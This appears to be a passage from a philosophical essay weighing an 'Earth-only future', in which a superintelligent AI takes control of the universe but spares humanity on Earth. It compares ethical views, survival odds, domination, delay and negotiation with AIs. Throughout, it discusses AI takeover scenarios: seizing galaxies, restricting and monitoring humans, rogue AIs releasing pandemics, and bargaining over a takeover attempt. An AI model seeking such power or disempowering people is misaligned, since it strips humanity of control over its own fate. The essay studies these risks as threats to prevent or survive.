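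Nate Soares also objects that slight concern might take a form that does people little good. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien species would try to teach it human values before granting its wishes. An AI could likewise prefer an improved version of humanity to the existing one. Even an AI that wanted to satisfy people's wishes would have to decide which wishes count, and whether a baby's wishes include growing up. Soares concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in exactly the right way, there would be a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he considers that a narrow target.

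Others might also offer the AI something in return for sparing people. It could one day meet aliens who care about humanity, or it could take part in acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate cooperate by predicting what each would do. Greenblatt gives about a 75% chance that acausal trade would make keeping humans alive worthwhile, provided that the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers more for something else. One of his critics thinks the AI's trading partners might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, or a pleasant zoo. Storing copies would leave the AI with more possible trading partners than keeping a living planet would. So trade could preserve humanity without letting it keep Earth.

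### Nesov's case for survival without power

Nesov considers survival with permanent disempowerment the most likely outcome. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he starts from the same premise as Greenblatt, that training on human data or partly successful alignment might leave AIs with some regard for humanity. He compares this to how people would probably treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few would let die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

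Nesov then asks why humans treat some animals so badly. Farm animals suffer because people profit from them, and wild species die out where protecting them is costly or difficult. A mature superintelligence would not need human labour or have anything to fear from people, so it would lack those reasons to mistreat them. He expects the greatest danger earlier, while AIs are strong enough to fight humanity but not to ignore it. That period might be long, because the first human-level AIs could delay superintelligence until they knew how to make it safe for themselves.

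He puts the chance that humanity ends up extinct or permanently disempowered at 90 to 95%, and above 95% if someone builds superintelligence by 2050. He puts the chance of extinction alone at 10 to 30%, which leaves 60 to 85% for humanity surviving but permanently disempowered. These numbers are one writer's opinion and aren't based on a model or data set.

One commenter objected that this outcome is unlikely to be stable across even small differences in how much AIs value people, since people would die out if AIs valued them a little less and would get a real share of power if AIs valued them a little more. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the range is wider than that. An AI might give humanity anything from a trillionth to a thousandth of its resources, and people would survive without ruling the universe.

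A more serious problem for anyone hoping for an Earth-only future is that Nesov's category includes a future in which everyone alive today dies. He mentions that a very stingy AI could skip even uploading people and later restart humanity from genetic data and archives. The future of humanity, as he defines it, would still continue. On a narrow person-affecting view, this would be about as bad as extinction, but on a satiable view it could still achieve most of the possible value.

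### Comfort, freedom and control

If the AI leaves people on Earth, their lives could go well in some respects and badly in others. Material comfort would be the easiest to provide, and Nesov thinks a capable AI could provide it while leaving people problems to solve for themselves.

Freedom within Earth is harder to guarantee. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might try to take the galaxies from the first. The first AI would therefore have a reason to restrict their research, monitor their computers and inspect anything they launched. People might still choose their governments, religions and careers, and most might never want to do anything the AI had forbidden.

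Control over humanity's fate is a third, separate matter. A society could have free elections and still have no say over whether it keeps receiving sunlight. The table shows how a society could have some of the three without the others.

| Life on Earth | Comfort | Freedom in daily life | Control over humanity's fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governing planet that the AI could retake at will | High | High | Little |
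| Well-run zoo | High | Low | None |
| Poor self-governing planet that no AI could retake | Low | High | Some |

Common-sense utopia, as Moorhouse and MacAskill describe it, has the first two, and they don't imagine its people living under a stronger power. An Earth-only future is as good as that utopia only if living under a much stronger power isn't bad in itself.

### Whether a kind master is still a harm

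Philip Pettit, a leading philosopher of republicanism, thinks that people can lack freedom even when they are left alone. He defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if the person affected has no control over it. A horse whose rider lets it wander is unfree in this sense, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

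Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, concludes that even a kind superintelligence would make people its pets. A democratic government can interfere in citizens' lives without dominating them because they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks an AI would still dominate people if it consulted them before acting, or if it were certain never to want to hurt them, because it could hurt them if it did want to. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People at an AI's mercy might spend their lives trying to please it, as a dog does its owner.

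*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that, on Pettit's account, citizens must share equally in controlling those in power, which is hard when the ruler vastly outperforms them. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) goes beyond Pettit's idea of freedom and holds that power over others also raises objections from social equality and collective self-determination. It argues that good results alone can't answer these objections, because whoever holds the power must also have legitimate authority. An AI that seized the universe would have trouble meeting that condition, however well it governed.

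Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also applies to a perfectly good God, who could interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck suggests that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some power to dominate their children, because without it the children would lose care and intimacy.

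Luck's main example happens to fit an Earth-only future closely. Humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, humanity's AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second is clearly better. An AI meant to prevent such attacks might well keep people in their own solar system.

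Luck's argument establishes that other goods can outweigh domination, but domination could still be a harm. The argument also applies only to the right kind of agent, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be one. An AI that took the galaxies for its own projects wouldn't be, unless it had confined people to protect someone they would have hurt.

Domination also comes in degrees, as Pettit allows. An AI that guards the edge of the solar system and never looks inside controls far fewer human choices than one that runs the police. Still, if Sparrow is right, humanity can't fully control Earth while a much stronger power exists nearby. An Earth-only future in the strict sense would then require an AI that is unable to come back.

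How much living under the AI would lower the value of the future depends on the ethical view. Suppose it halved the value of everything in a flourishing solar system. If value has an upper limit, and a tenth of such a solar system is enough to reach half of it, the score would fall only from 0.91 to 0.83 of the limit, because the first half of the solar system's value contributes most of the score. On a person-affecting view, the people living there would lose half of what their lives could have been worth. Someone with a republican view of freedom might reject both calculations, because in each of them enough comfort could make up for any loss of freedom.

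### Losing influence that few individuals have

An Earth-only future could also come about without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because they can't run without them. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. A state that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. That reason would weaken if the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies instead.

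Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or public payments, but their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own goals.

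The AI researcher Beren Millidge answers that nearly everyone already lives this way. A typical person has no noticeable effect on the economy, elections or which technologies other people invent. Recommendation algorithms choose much of what she watches, and her children grow up to hold beliefs she didn't teach them. Yet she may be happy, because her family, friends and hobbies matter more to her than the course of history. Millidge doubts she would mind much if AIs replaced the distant bankers, engineers and officials who shape her life now, especially if she no longer had to work. He points to the descendants of aristocrats, who lost their political power but live far more comfortably than their ancestors did.

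This is a good reply to the claim that life without control over humanity's fate must be miserable, but it doesn't answer the worry about what keeps life comfortable. One vote almost never decides an election, but a government that let millions of voters starve would lose the next one. Each voter benefits from this shared power, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. The aristocrats' descendants also live in societies where other people still have that power. Millidge accepts that losing it would be bad for humanity as a whole. He also accepts that under intense competition AIs might gradually take whatever they had left to people, but he thinks they might cooperate well enough to avoid this.

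So comfort and control are less separate than they look in the table above, because people who couldn't defend their share would stay comfortable only as long as someone else wanted them to.

### How long it could last

Earth should stay habitable for around a billion years, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. Mirrors in space could shade the planet and extend that period towards the five billion years or so that the Sun will keep shining, but people confined to Earth would need the AI's permission to install them. Once the Sun stopped shining, people would need stored energy.

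The next table gives rough estimates of how long various energy stores would last. The first column of years assumes that people use as much power as Earth now receives in sunlight. The second assumes 1% of that, enough for the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia. All the figures assume perfect efficiency, and all except those in the third row rely on nuclear fusion.

| Energy store | Joules | Years at Earth's full sunlight | Years at 1% of it |
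|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in Earth's oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| Hydrogen in Jupiter | 8 × 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| The Sun's remaining output, collected and stored | 6 × 10⁴³ | 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ |
| All the Sun's hydrogen, if people took the Sun apart | 9 × 10⁴⁴ | 10²⁰ | 10²² |

Keeping the solar system rather than just Earth would therefore make an even larger difference to how long people could last than to how comfortably they could live. With Earth alone, the hundred billion people could last another 250 million years after the Sun failed, if they had saved the deuterium before the oceans boiled away. They could last a trillion times as long as the Sun will shine if they had the whole solar system. Nesov adds that protons may eventually decay, which would destroy any store of matter, but experiments suggest that this would take more than 10³⁴ years,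 so the fuel would run out first.

The AI's restraint might end long before the fuel runs out. If the chance of it ending were the same every year, that chance would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Earth to have an even chance of surviving a billion years. No human promise, treaty or institution has lasted anywhere near that long. If a thousand independent AIs could each seize Earth, the yearly chance for each one would have to be a thousand times smaller.

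A constant yearly risk may be the wrong model for an AI, though. Digital minds can copy themselves with almost no errors and check their successors before handing over power. Nesov argues that if AIs prevent their values from drifting, even minimal goodwill towards humanity would persist indefinitely. If there is a 30% chance that the AI permanently fixes its goals in a form that protects Earth, then the chance that Earth remains safe for five billion years is at least 30%, no matter how unreliable the protection would be otherwise. Most of the risk would fall in the early years, before anyone on Earth could tell whether the AI had fixed its goals in this way.

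The amount the AI loses by sparing Earth would also change over time. It is highest at the start, when each month of delay loses a quarter of a galaxy. Once the probes have left, the AI gives up only Earth's own matter and light, though it must also keep the gap in the swarm open as old collectors drift and fail. Much later, when the stars have burnt out and the AI has used most of its own fuel, humanity could own a much larger share of what is left if it has carefully kept a solar system's worth of hydrogen. The AI would then have more to gain by taking it.

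## Is keeping Earth a worthwhile fallback target?

Nearly everyone would rather live on an Earth that an AI has spared than die in its takeover, even if nobody knew how long the AI would leave Earth alone. That makes an Earth-only future a natural fallback target, meaning an outcome worth securing in case the best one is unattainable. But money and talent spent on securing Earth could go to other work, including work that might let humanity keep the rest of the universe as well.

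Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. Project A moves a probability *d* from extinction to an Earth-only future worth *v*. Project B moves a probability *g* from extinction to the best feasible future, which is worth 1. Project A adds *dv* to the expected value of the future and Project B adds *g*, so A is better when

*dv* > *g*, or *d*/*g* > 1/*v*.

Project B might instead leave the probability of extinction unchanged and shift probability from Earth-only futures to the best feasible one. Each unit of probability it moves then adds only 1 − *v*, so A is better when *d*/*g* > (1 − *v*)/*v*. The table shows how much probability A has to move, relative to B, to break even.

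| Value of the Earth-only future (*v*) | If B prevents extinction | If B improves Earth-only futures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 5 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Suppose A would shift one percentage point of probability from extinction to the Earth-only future, and B would shift a tenth of a point from extinction to the best future. On a satiable view that sets *v*, the value of the Earth-only future, at 0.8, A is eight times as good as B. If *v* is 0.0001, B is a thousand times as good as A. If *v* is 5 × 10⁻²², the total view's value for a solar system when the other galaxies go to waste, B is 2 × 10²⁰ times as good as A. At that value, even turning certain extinction into a certain Earth-only future would be worth no more than an extra 1 in 2 × 10²¹ chance of the best future.

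Narrow person-affecting views are close to the opposite extreme. By Bostrom's figures, people alive today would live for about 1,400 years on average if they had advanced medicine, whether or not humanity could use other stars. If value is measured in extra years of life for these people, *v* is close to 1, and A only has to move as much probability as B.

On the total view, *v* also includes the value of whatever the AI does with the rest of the universe, so *v* is about 0.25 if Christiano's guess of 25% is right. But using this *v* would mislead a foundation whose Project A makes an AI takeover easier to survive, because an AI that kills everyone might use the galaxies in the same way as one that spares Earth. If so, sparing Earth would add only the solar system's own 5 × 10⁻²², and the break-even ratio would still be 2 × 10²¹ rather than 1/0.25 = 4.

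### A cautious option and an ambitious one

Most real choices also affect the chance of something worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two hypothetical options: a safety-focused one that very probably leads to common-sense utopia, and an upside-focused one that aims for a near-best future but risks dystopia.

| Outcome | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
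|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

The analysis covers three utilitarian views. One sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one sets both an upper and a lower limit, and one sets only an upper limit. The totals in the next table come from multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The calculation treats the near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst.

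| View | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

For example, with a ceiling and a floor, the safety-focused option scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and the upside-focused option scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Without the floor, the 10% risk of dystopia subtracts 1,000 instead of 0.1.

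The view without limits would favour the safety-focused option if common-sense utopia were worth more than about 0.61, or if the worst future were more than 6.5 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a total utilitarian could therefore choose the safety-focused option, but she would do so to protect the universe from dystopia and would care very little about the utopia itself. An Earth-only future gives her that protection only if whoever controls the other stars doesn't fill them with suffering.

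On the view with a ceiling and a floor, the cautious option scores higher even without the risk of dystopia. If the ambitious option's 10% risk of dystopia were replaced by a further 10% risk of extinction, it would score 0.7, still below the cautious option's 0.77.

### How much each view has at stake

Someone unsure which view is right might average the scores. With a third of her credence in each view, the safety-focused option gets 0.53 and the upside-focused option gets −332.7. Almost all of that difference comes from the view with a ceiling only. A credence of 0.02% in that view, with the rest split equally between the other two, would make the safety-focused option better. With equal credence in all three, the upside-focused option would be better only if its risk of dystopia fell below about one in 20,000.

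This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view. Other ways of putting the views on a common scale can reverse the result.

One alternative is to equalise variance. This method assigns a probability to each outcome, uses those probabilities to calculate the standard deviation of a view's scores (how widely they spread around their average), and divides the scores by it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), arguing that it most plausibly gives every theory an equal say.

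The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If all four outcomes are equally likely, scores on the ceiling-only view have a spread of about 4,330, and dividing by that spread turns the view's −999.3 into −0.23. The upside-focused option then wins, 0.46 to 0.35. If the probabilities are instead 10% for the best future, 40% for common-sense utopia, 49.9% for extinction and 0.1% for the worst future, the spread is about 316, the −999.3 becomes −3.2, and the safety-focused option wins, 0.66 to 0.08. Under their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

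They also describe a pairwise method, which uses points on which two views agree. The view without limits and the ceiling-only view both hold that twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. In the example, the view without limits scores that future at −1 and the ceiling-only view scores it at −10,000, so we multiply every score on the view without limits by 10,000 to make them match. The two views with a ceiling already agree about good futures, so their scores stay as they are.

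| Method | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Same stakes between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Equal variance, all outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Equal variance, worst future very unlikely | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

Each method uses its own units, so values can be compared only within a row. Under the pairwise method, the ambitious option is ten times as good as the cautious one. Under the simple average, it looked catastrophic with the same credences and probabilities.

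No method is generally accepted. A collaborator on the research behind the variance method writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled way to scale each theory separately failed "in a certain sense". According to the post, any method that respects unanimous agreement and doesn't simply let one theory decide can change its recommendation when an irrelevant option is added, and can reward a theory's advocates for misreporting its values.

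Moorhouse and MacAskill think they can rule out the simple average. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the total view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Anyone who kept its value fixed at 1 would have had to shrink the total view's score for everything else, including saving a million lives, by the same factor. They argue that it would be absurd to give the total view a billionth of its former influence because the universe turned out to be large. On the methods they find most plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on views that set no limit on value, so those views usually deserve more influence over choices between futures better than extinction.

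Whether the fallback is worthwhile depends heavily on how much more influence they get. The next table returns to Projects A and B, with B preventing extinction. It assumes someone divides her credence between a satiable view on which the Earth-only future is worth 0.8 and the total view, on which it is worth 5 × 10⁻²². Each entry shows how many times more probability A has to move than B.

| Credence in the satiable view | Same stakes on both views | 1,000 times more at stake on the total view | Both views agree on the value of one flourishing solar system |
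|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 11,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1,250 | 10²¹ |
| 90% | 1.4 | 140 | 2 × 10²⁰ |

If the stakes are the same on both views, even a 10% credence that one solar system is nearly enough makes the fallback a serious competitor. If one solar system has the same value on both views, a 90% credence hardly helps the fallback, because 1.6 × 10²¹ times as much is then at stake on the total view. The last column, which may look extreme, follows from the natural thought that someone who comes to believe in a ceiling on value needn't change her mind about how good a single happy world is.

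### A bargain made before knowing the size of the universe

Wei Dai's essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) summarises a reason he has suggested for giving the total view less influence. Someone who is partly a total utilitarian should once have been willing to give that view less influence in a modest universe in exchange for more influence in a much larger one. Our universe has turned out to be modest compared with what might have been possible, so perhaps she should act as though she had made that trade.

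In an example of the trade, two delegates each control half of one person's efforts. One holds the total view and the other a satiable view. They don't yet know how much of the universe people will be able to reach, but they think the reachable part is equally likely to contain 2 × 10²¹ stars or a million times as many.

The total utilitarian values a share of control a million times more if the universe is large. The other delegate values it the same either way, because a tiny part of either universe would be enough. So they agree that if the universe is large, the total utilitarian will control 60% of the person's efforts instead of 50%, and if it is small, the other delegate will control all of them. The total utilitarian gives up 50 percentage points of control in the small universe for 10 in the large one, where each is worth a million times more to it. The other delegate gives up 10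 points and gains 50.

Then they learn that the universe is small. If the deal holds, the person should now act as if she were certain of the satiable view. With *v* at 0.8, she should choose Project A whenever it moves more than 1.25 times as much probability as B, even if she is still strongly drawn to the total view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this reply in a footnote, accepting that if advocates of views without limits could choose where those views had influence before anyone knew what the world was like, they would choose worlds with room for far more value than ours, perhaps infinitely more. Those views would then have very little influence over what we do here.

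The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. A total utilitarian can accept that she would have agreed to it and still refuse to give up real galaxies now for nothing in return. Wei Dai himself writes that total utilitarians may reject the argument for various reasons.

The result also depends on when the imaginary bargaining takes place. Delegates bargaining in 1900 might have considered both a universe of one galaxy and a universe of billions of galaxies. The total utilitarian would have bargained for more influence in the larger universe, which is the one we live in, so the same procedure would now give the total view more say. This fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about the 1920s. Anyone defending Wei Dai's conclusion has to explain why the delegates should start without knowing any physics, and which larger universes they should have taken seriously.

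A total utilitarian who accepted the deal might also look for ways to affect larger universes. Wei Dai mentions the possibility that we live in a simulation inside a universe with far more computing power, which our descendants could influence or even move to. He thinks this would require even better philosophical judgement than using our own universe well, so he wants civilisation to become much better at philosophy before it acts. People confined to Earth could keep doing philosophy for millions of years, but the AI would hold almost all the computing power they might need to look for ways to affect larger universes.

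### What work on the fallback could achieve

Keeping Earth appeals to people with an unusually wide range of ethical views. A flourishing Earth is better than extinction on the total view, on most satiable views and for nearly everyone alive today, as long as sparing it doesn't make the AI behave worse elsewhere. If Greenblatt is right that sparing the planet would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, people might be able to make an AI care about them enough to spare that much, even if they failed to align it with human values in general.

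The number of lives at stake is large by ordinary standards. If an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening, a project that lowers the share of people it would kill by one percentage point saves 16 million lives in expectation. Greenblatt mentions that some precautions could save lives even without preventing a takeover. For instance, one of several rogue AIs could release a pandemic in a failed takeover attempt, and precautions could reduce the deaths it caused even if another AI eventually succeeded.

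On a satiable view, making a takeover survivable can be a better use of effort than preventing one. With the same 20% chance of a takeover and Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance that a takeover causes extinction, lowering the 25% to 20% moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival. If survivors keep a future worth 0.8, this adds 0.008. Lowering the chance of a takeover from 20% to 19% adds only 0.004, even if avoiding a takeover always leads to the best future, because three-quarters of the prevented takeovers would have led to a future worth 0.8 anyway. On the total view, prevention adds 0.01 and survivability adds 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

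The assumption that survivors would have a future worth 0.8 is generous, since Greenblatt counts people in shelters on a ruined planet as survivors. A project that saves a few thousand people in bunkers may do almost nothing to secure a flourishing Earth.

Greenblatt doesn't expect the odds of survival to matter much for priorities. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he writes that changing one's estimate of the chance that a takeover would cause extinction from 90% to 10%, or the reverse, probably shouldn't change what people do on typical worldviews. Humanity would lose power in either case, and the cosmic endowment would probably go to much worse uses.

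Greenblatt's claim holds almost exactly on the total view, where preventing a takeover is worth about the same whether or not people would have survived it. On the satiable view with *v* at 0.8, prevention is worth 0.92 if people would survive only 10% of takeovers and 0.28 if they would survive 90%, a difference of slightly more than a factor of three. Estimates of how much a project reduces the risk of a takeover could easily be wrong by more than that, so his advice is reasonable even for many people who think Earth would be enough. But the advice is about beliefs about the odds of survival, and someone who can change those odds may still find it worthwhile to do so.

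### What it could cost

Work on the fallback could lead people to settle for too little. An AI that could threaten humanity but wasn't sure to win might be willing to negotiate. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill gives the example of an AI that has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will demand at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. By the same arithmetic, an AI with a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe would accept half the galaxies. Humanity would have to settle for the solar system alone only if the AI's chance of success was within 5 × 10⁻²² of certainty. Anyone who had already announced that Earth was enough would be conceding far more than they needed to, with nothing in return.

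MacAskill wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. He compares them to citizens of rich democracies, who rarely rebel because they have comfortable lives to lose. Humanity could then keep more than half. But he points out that no court would enforce such a deal for an AI, and that the AI couldn't easily tell a real offer from a test. An AI that doesn't believe the offer may act as though there were none.

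Belief in a fallback could also make people more willing to take risks. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's timing model, the prospect of surviving on Earth cut the best delay before launching superintelligence from 9.4 years to 2.8. The shorter delay is right if only the remaining years of people alive today count. On the total view, it raises the risk of losing almost everything, and the fallback makes up for almost none of that loss.

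The formula for the two projects can be extended to measure this harm. Suppose Project A moves probability *d* from extinction to the Earth-only future, but also moves probability *b* from the best future to the Earth-only future because people become less ambitious or less careful. The project does more good than harm when *b*/*d* is below *v*/(1 − *v*).

| Value of the Earth-only future (*v*) | Most probability of the best future worth losing, per percentage point of extinction risk removed |
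|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 percentage points |
| 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻²² percentage points |

On the total view, almost any side effect on humanity's ambitions would make keeping Earth a harmful fallback target, but on the satiable view, the side effect would have to be four times as large as the benefit.

Wording can contribute to the problem, because people may hear "humanity survives" as good news even though the same future could involve losing every star but one. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An Earth-only future is a failure by that standard, even if it might sound OK, because the rule is meant to minimise the risk of missing out on space settlement altogether. Forethought's *Better Futures* series likewise counts permanent disempowerment, along with extinction, as a failure to "survive". This avoids false comfort,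 but on a satiable view it puts a future worth 0.8 in the same category as one worth 0.

The same series gives a reason to worry about diverting effort. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding futures with almost no value, and that the other futures are on average 10% as good as the best one. Removing the whole 20% risk would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best future's value. Making all the other futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising their average from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing the risk entirely.

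These figures assume that surviving futures fall far short of the best, which someone who thinks value has a low ceiling would dispute. They also measure only the potential gain, and MacAskill thinks improving surviving futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophes. He doesn't claim to know that improving them deserves priority. But he adds, crediting Philip Trammell, that a world that needs rescuing is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile, so its future after a rescue will tend to be worse than average. An Earth that survives a takeover through luck or last-minute precautions might well be such a world.

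### Whether to wait instead

Nesov would rather delay building AI. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that people who debate when to build it use the wrong timescale, because waiting perhaps a thousand years could get humanity far more than a small part of the universe.

Waiting a thousand years would put only about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, at about three a year, which is about one in seven million of the galaxies in the endowment. The main danger is that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Nesov answers that people cause almost all the existential risks that matter over a thousand years, and that a world able to stop everyone from building superintelligence for that long could probably control engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons too. He therefore thinks it is self-defeating to oppose a pause by claiming both that coordination is too difficult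 and that other risks are too great.

His reply is less convincing for a pause that only partly works. A world might restrict a few expensive computing centres but fail to control thousands of biology laboratories. It might also maintain the pause for a century, then lose the ability to enforce it after a disaster.

How much risk is worth taking again depends on the value of Earth. Suppose that without a pause humanity has a 7.5% chance of the best future, a 72.5% chance of an Earth-only future and a 20% chance of extinction. These are the midpoints of Nesov's estimates if avoiding both bad outcomes counts as the best future. Suppose also that if humanity got through a thousand-year pause, its chance of the best future would rise to 50% and the other two chances would fall in proportion.

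| View | Value without a pause | Value after a successful pause | Highest acceptable risk of extinction during the pause | Same risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.075 | 0.5 | 85% | 0.19% |
| Satiable view (*v* = 0.8) | 0.655 | 0.81 | 19% | 0.02% |

Even someone who thinks Earth would be nearly enough should accept a fair amount of risk for the pause. But having a good fallback makes her much less patient than a total utilitarian. Someone with a narrow person-affecting view might reject the pause outright for the sake of people alive today.

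### Keeping options open

MacAskill proposes a target that doesn't require us to decide yet how much Earth is worth. In an essay on the idea, Forethought calls it "viatopia", a society that is not yet ideal but is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

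The *Better Futures* series suggests that such a society might have a very low risk of existential catastrophe, allow people with many different moral views to flourish, keep many futures possible, and make major decisions after careful reflection. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled a way of making decisions and left later generations free to experiment. He contrasts this approach with designing a utopia, since past utopias soon came to look dystopian, and with fixing obvious problems one at a time, which could miss threats to humanity's existence.

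A society like this could live entirely on Earth for a long time. Its daily life and politics might be the same as in an Earth-only future, but nobody else would own the rest of the universe yet. If such a society has a 10% chance of eventually reaching the best feasible future, it is worth about 0.1 on the total view, 2 × 10²⁰ times as much as a solar system whose people can never leave. If it waited 10,000 years, it would lose about 30,000 galaxies, or 1.5 millionths of the endowment.

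A period of reflection would require preventing anyone from claiming other stars before it ended. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that probes could leave for every reachable galaxy within hours, a single company or government with a swarm of solar collectors could end the reflection that quickly. The *Better Futures* series lists several ways to keep options open, including rules for space, explicitly temporary commitments, a slower intelligence explosion and the prevention of autocracy.

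Temporary commitments are especially relevant to an Earth-only future because they let people accept that future as insurance without locking it in. Developers could train every advanced AI to protect Earth if it escaped human control. This would give up no galaxies and would matter only if control had already failed. A government could also agree not to send anything beyond the solar system for a century and then renegotiate. In contrast, a permanent treaty that gave an AI everything outside the solar system would make the fallback the only possible outcome.

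Some views would still support the permanent treaty. At the same midpoints of Nesov's estimates, humanity has a 7.5% chance of the best future, a 72.5% chance of keeping only Earth and a 20% chance of extinction. On a satiable view with *v* at 0.8, taking those chances is worth 0.655, so a reliable treaty worth 0.8 would be better. If the chances were instead 60%, 30% and 10%, taking them would be worth 0.84 on the same view, and humanity should refuse the treaty. A total utilitarian would refuse it in both cases.

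People who disagree about the ceiling on value all have a reason to delay such a treaty if they can do so safely. They can still give up the rest of the universe later if they conclude that one planet is enough, but once they sign, they can't get it back if they conclude that the total view was right. On the satiable view with *v* at 0.8, delay is worthwhile if it adds less than one percentage point of extinction risk for every four points it adds to the chance of the best future. An AI that already holds all the power has no need to offer anyone this choice, so people who want to keep the choice have to act before a takeover.
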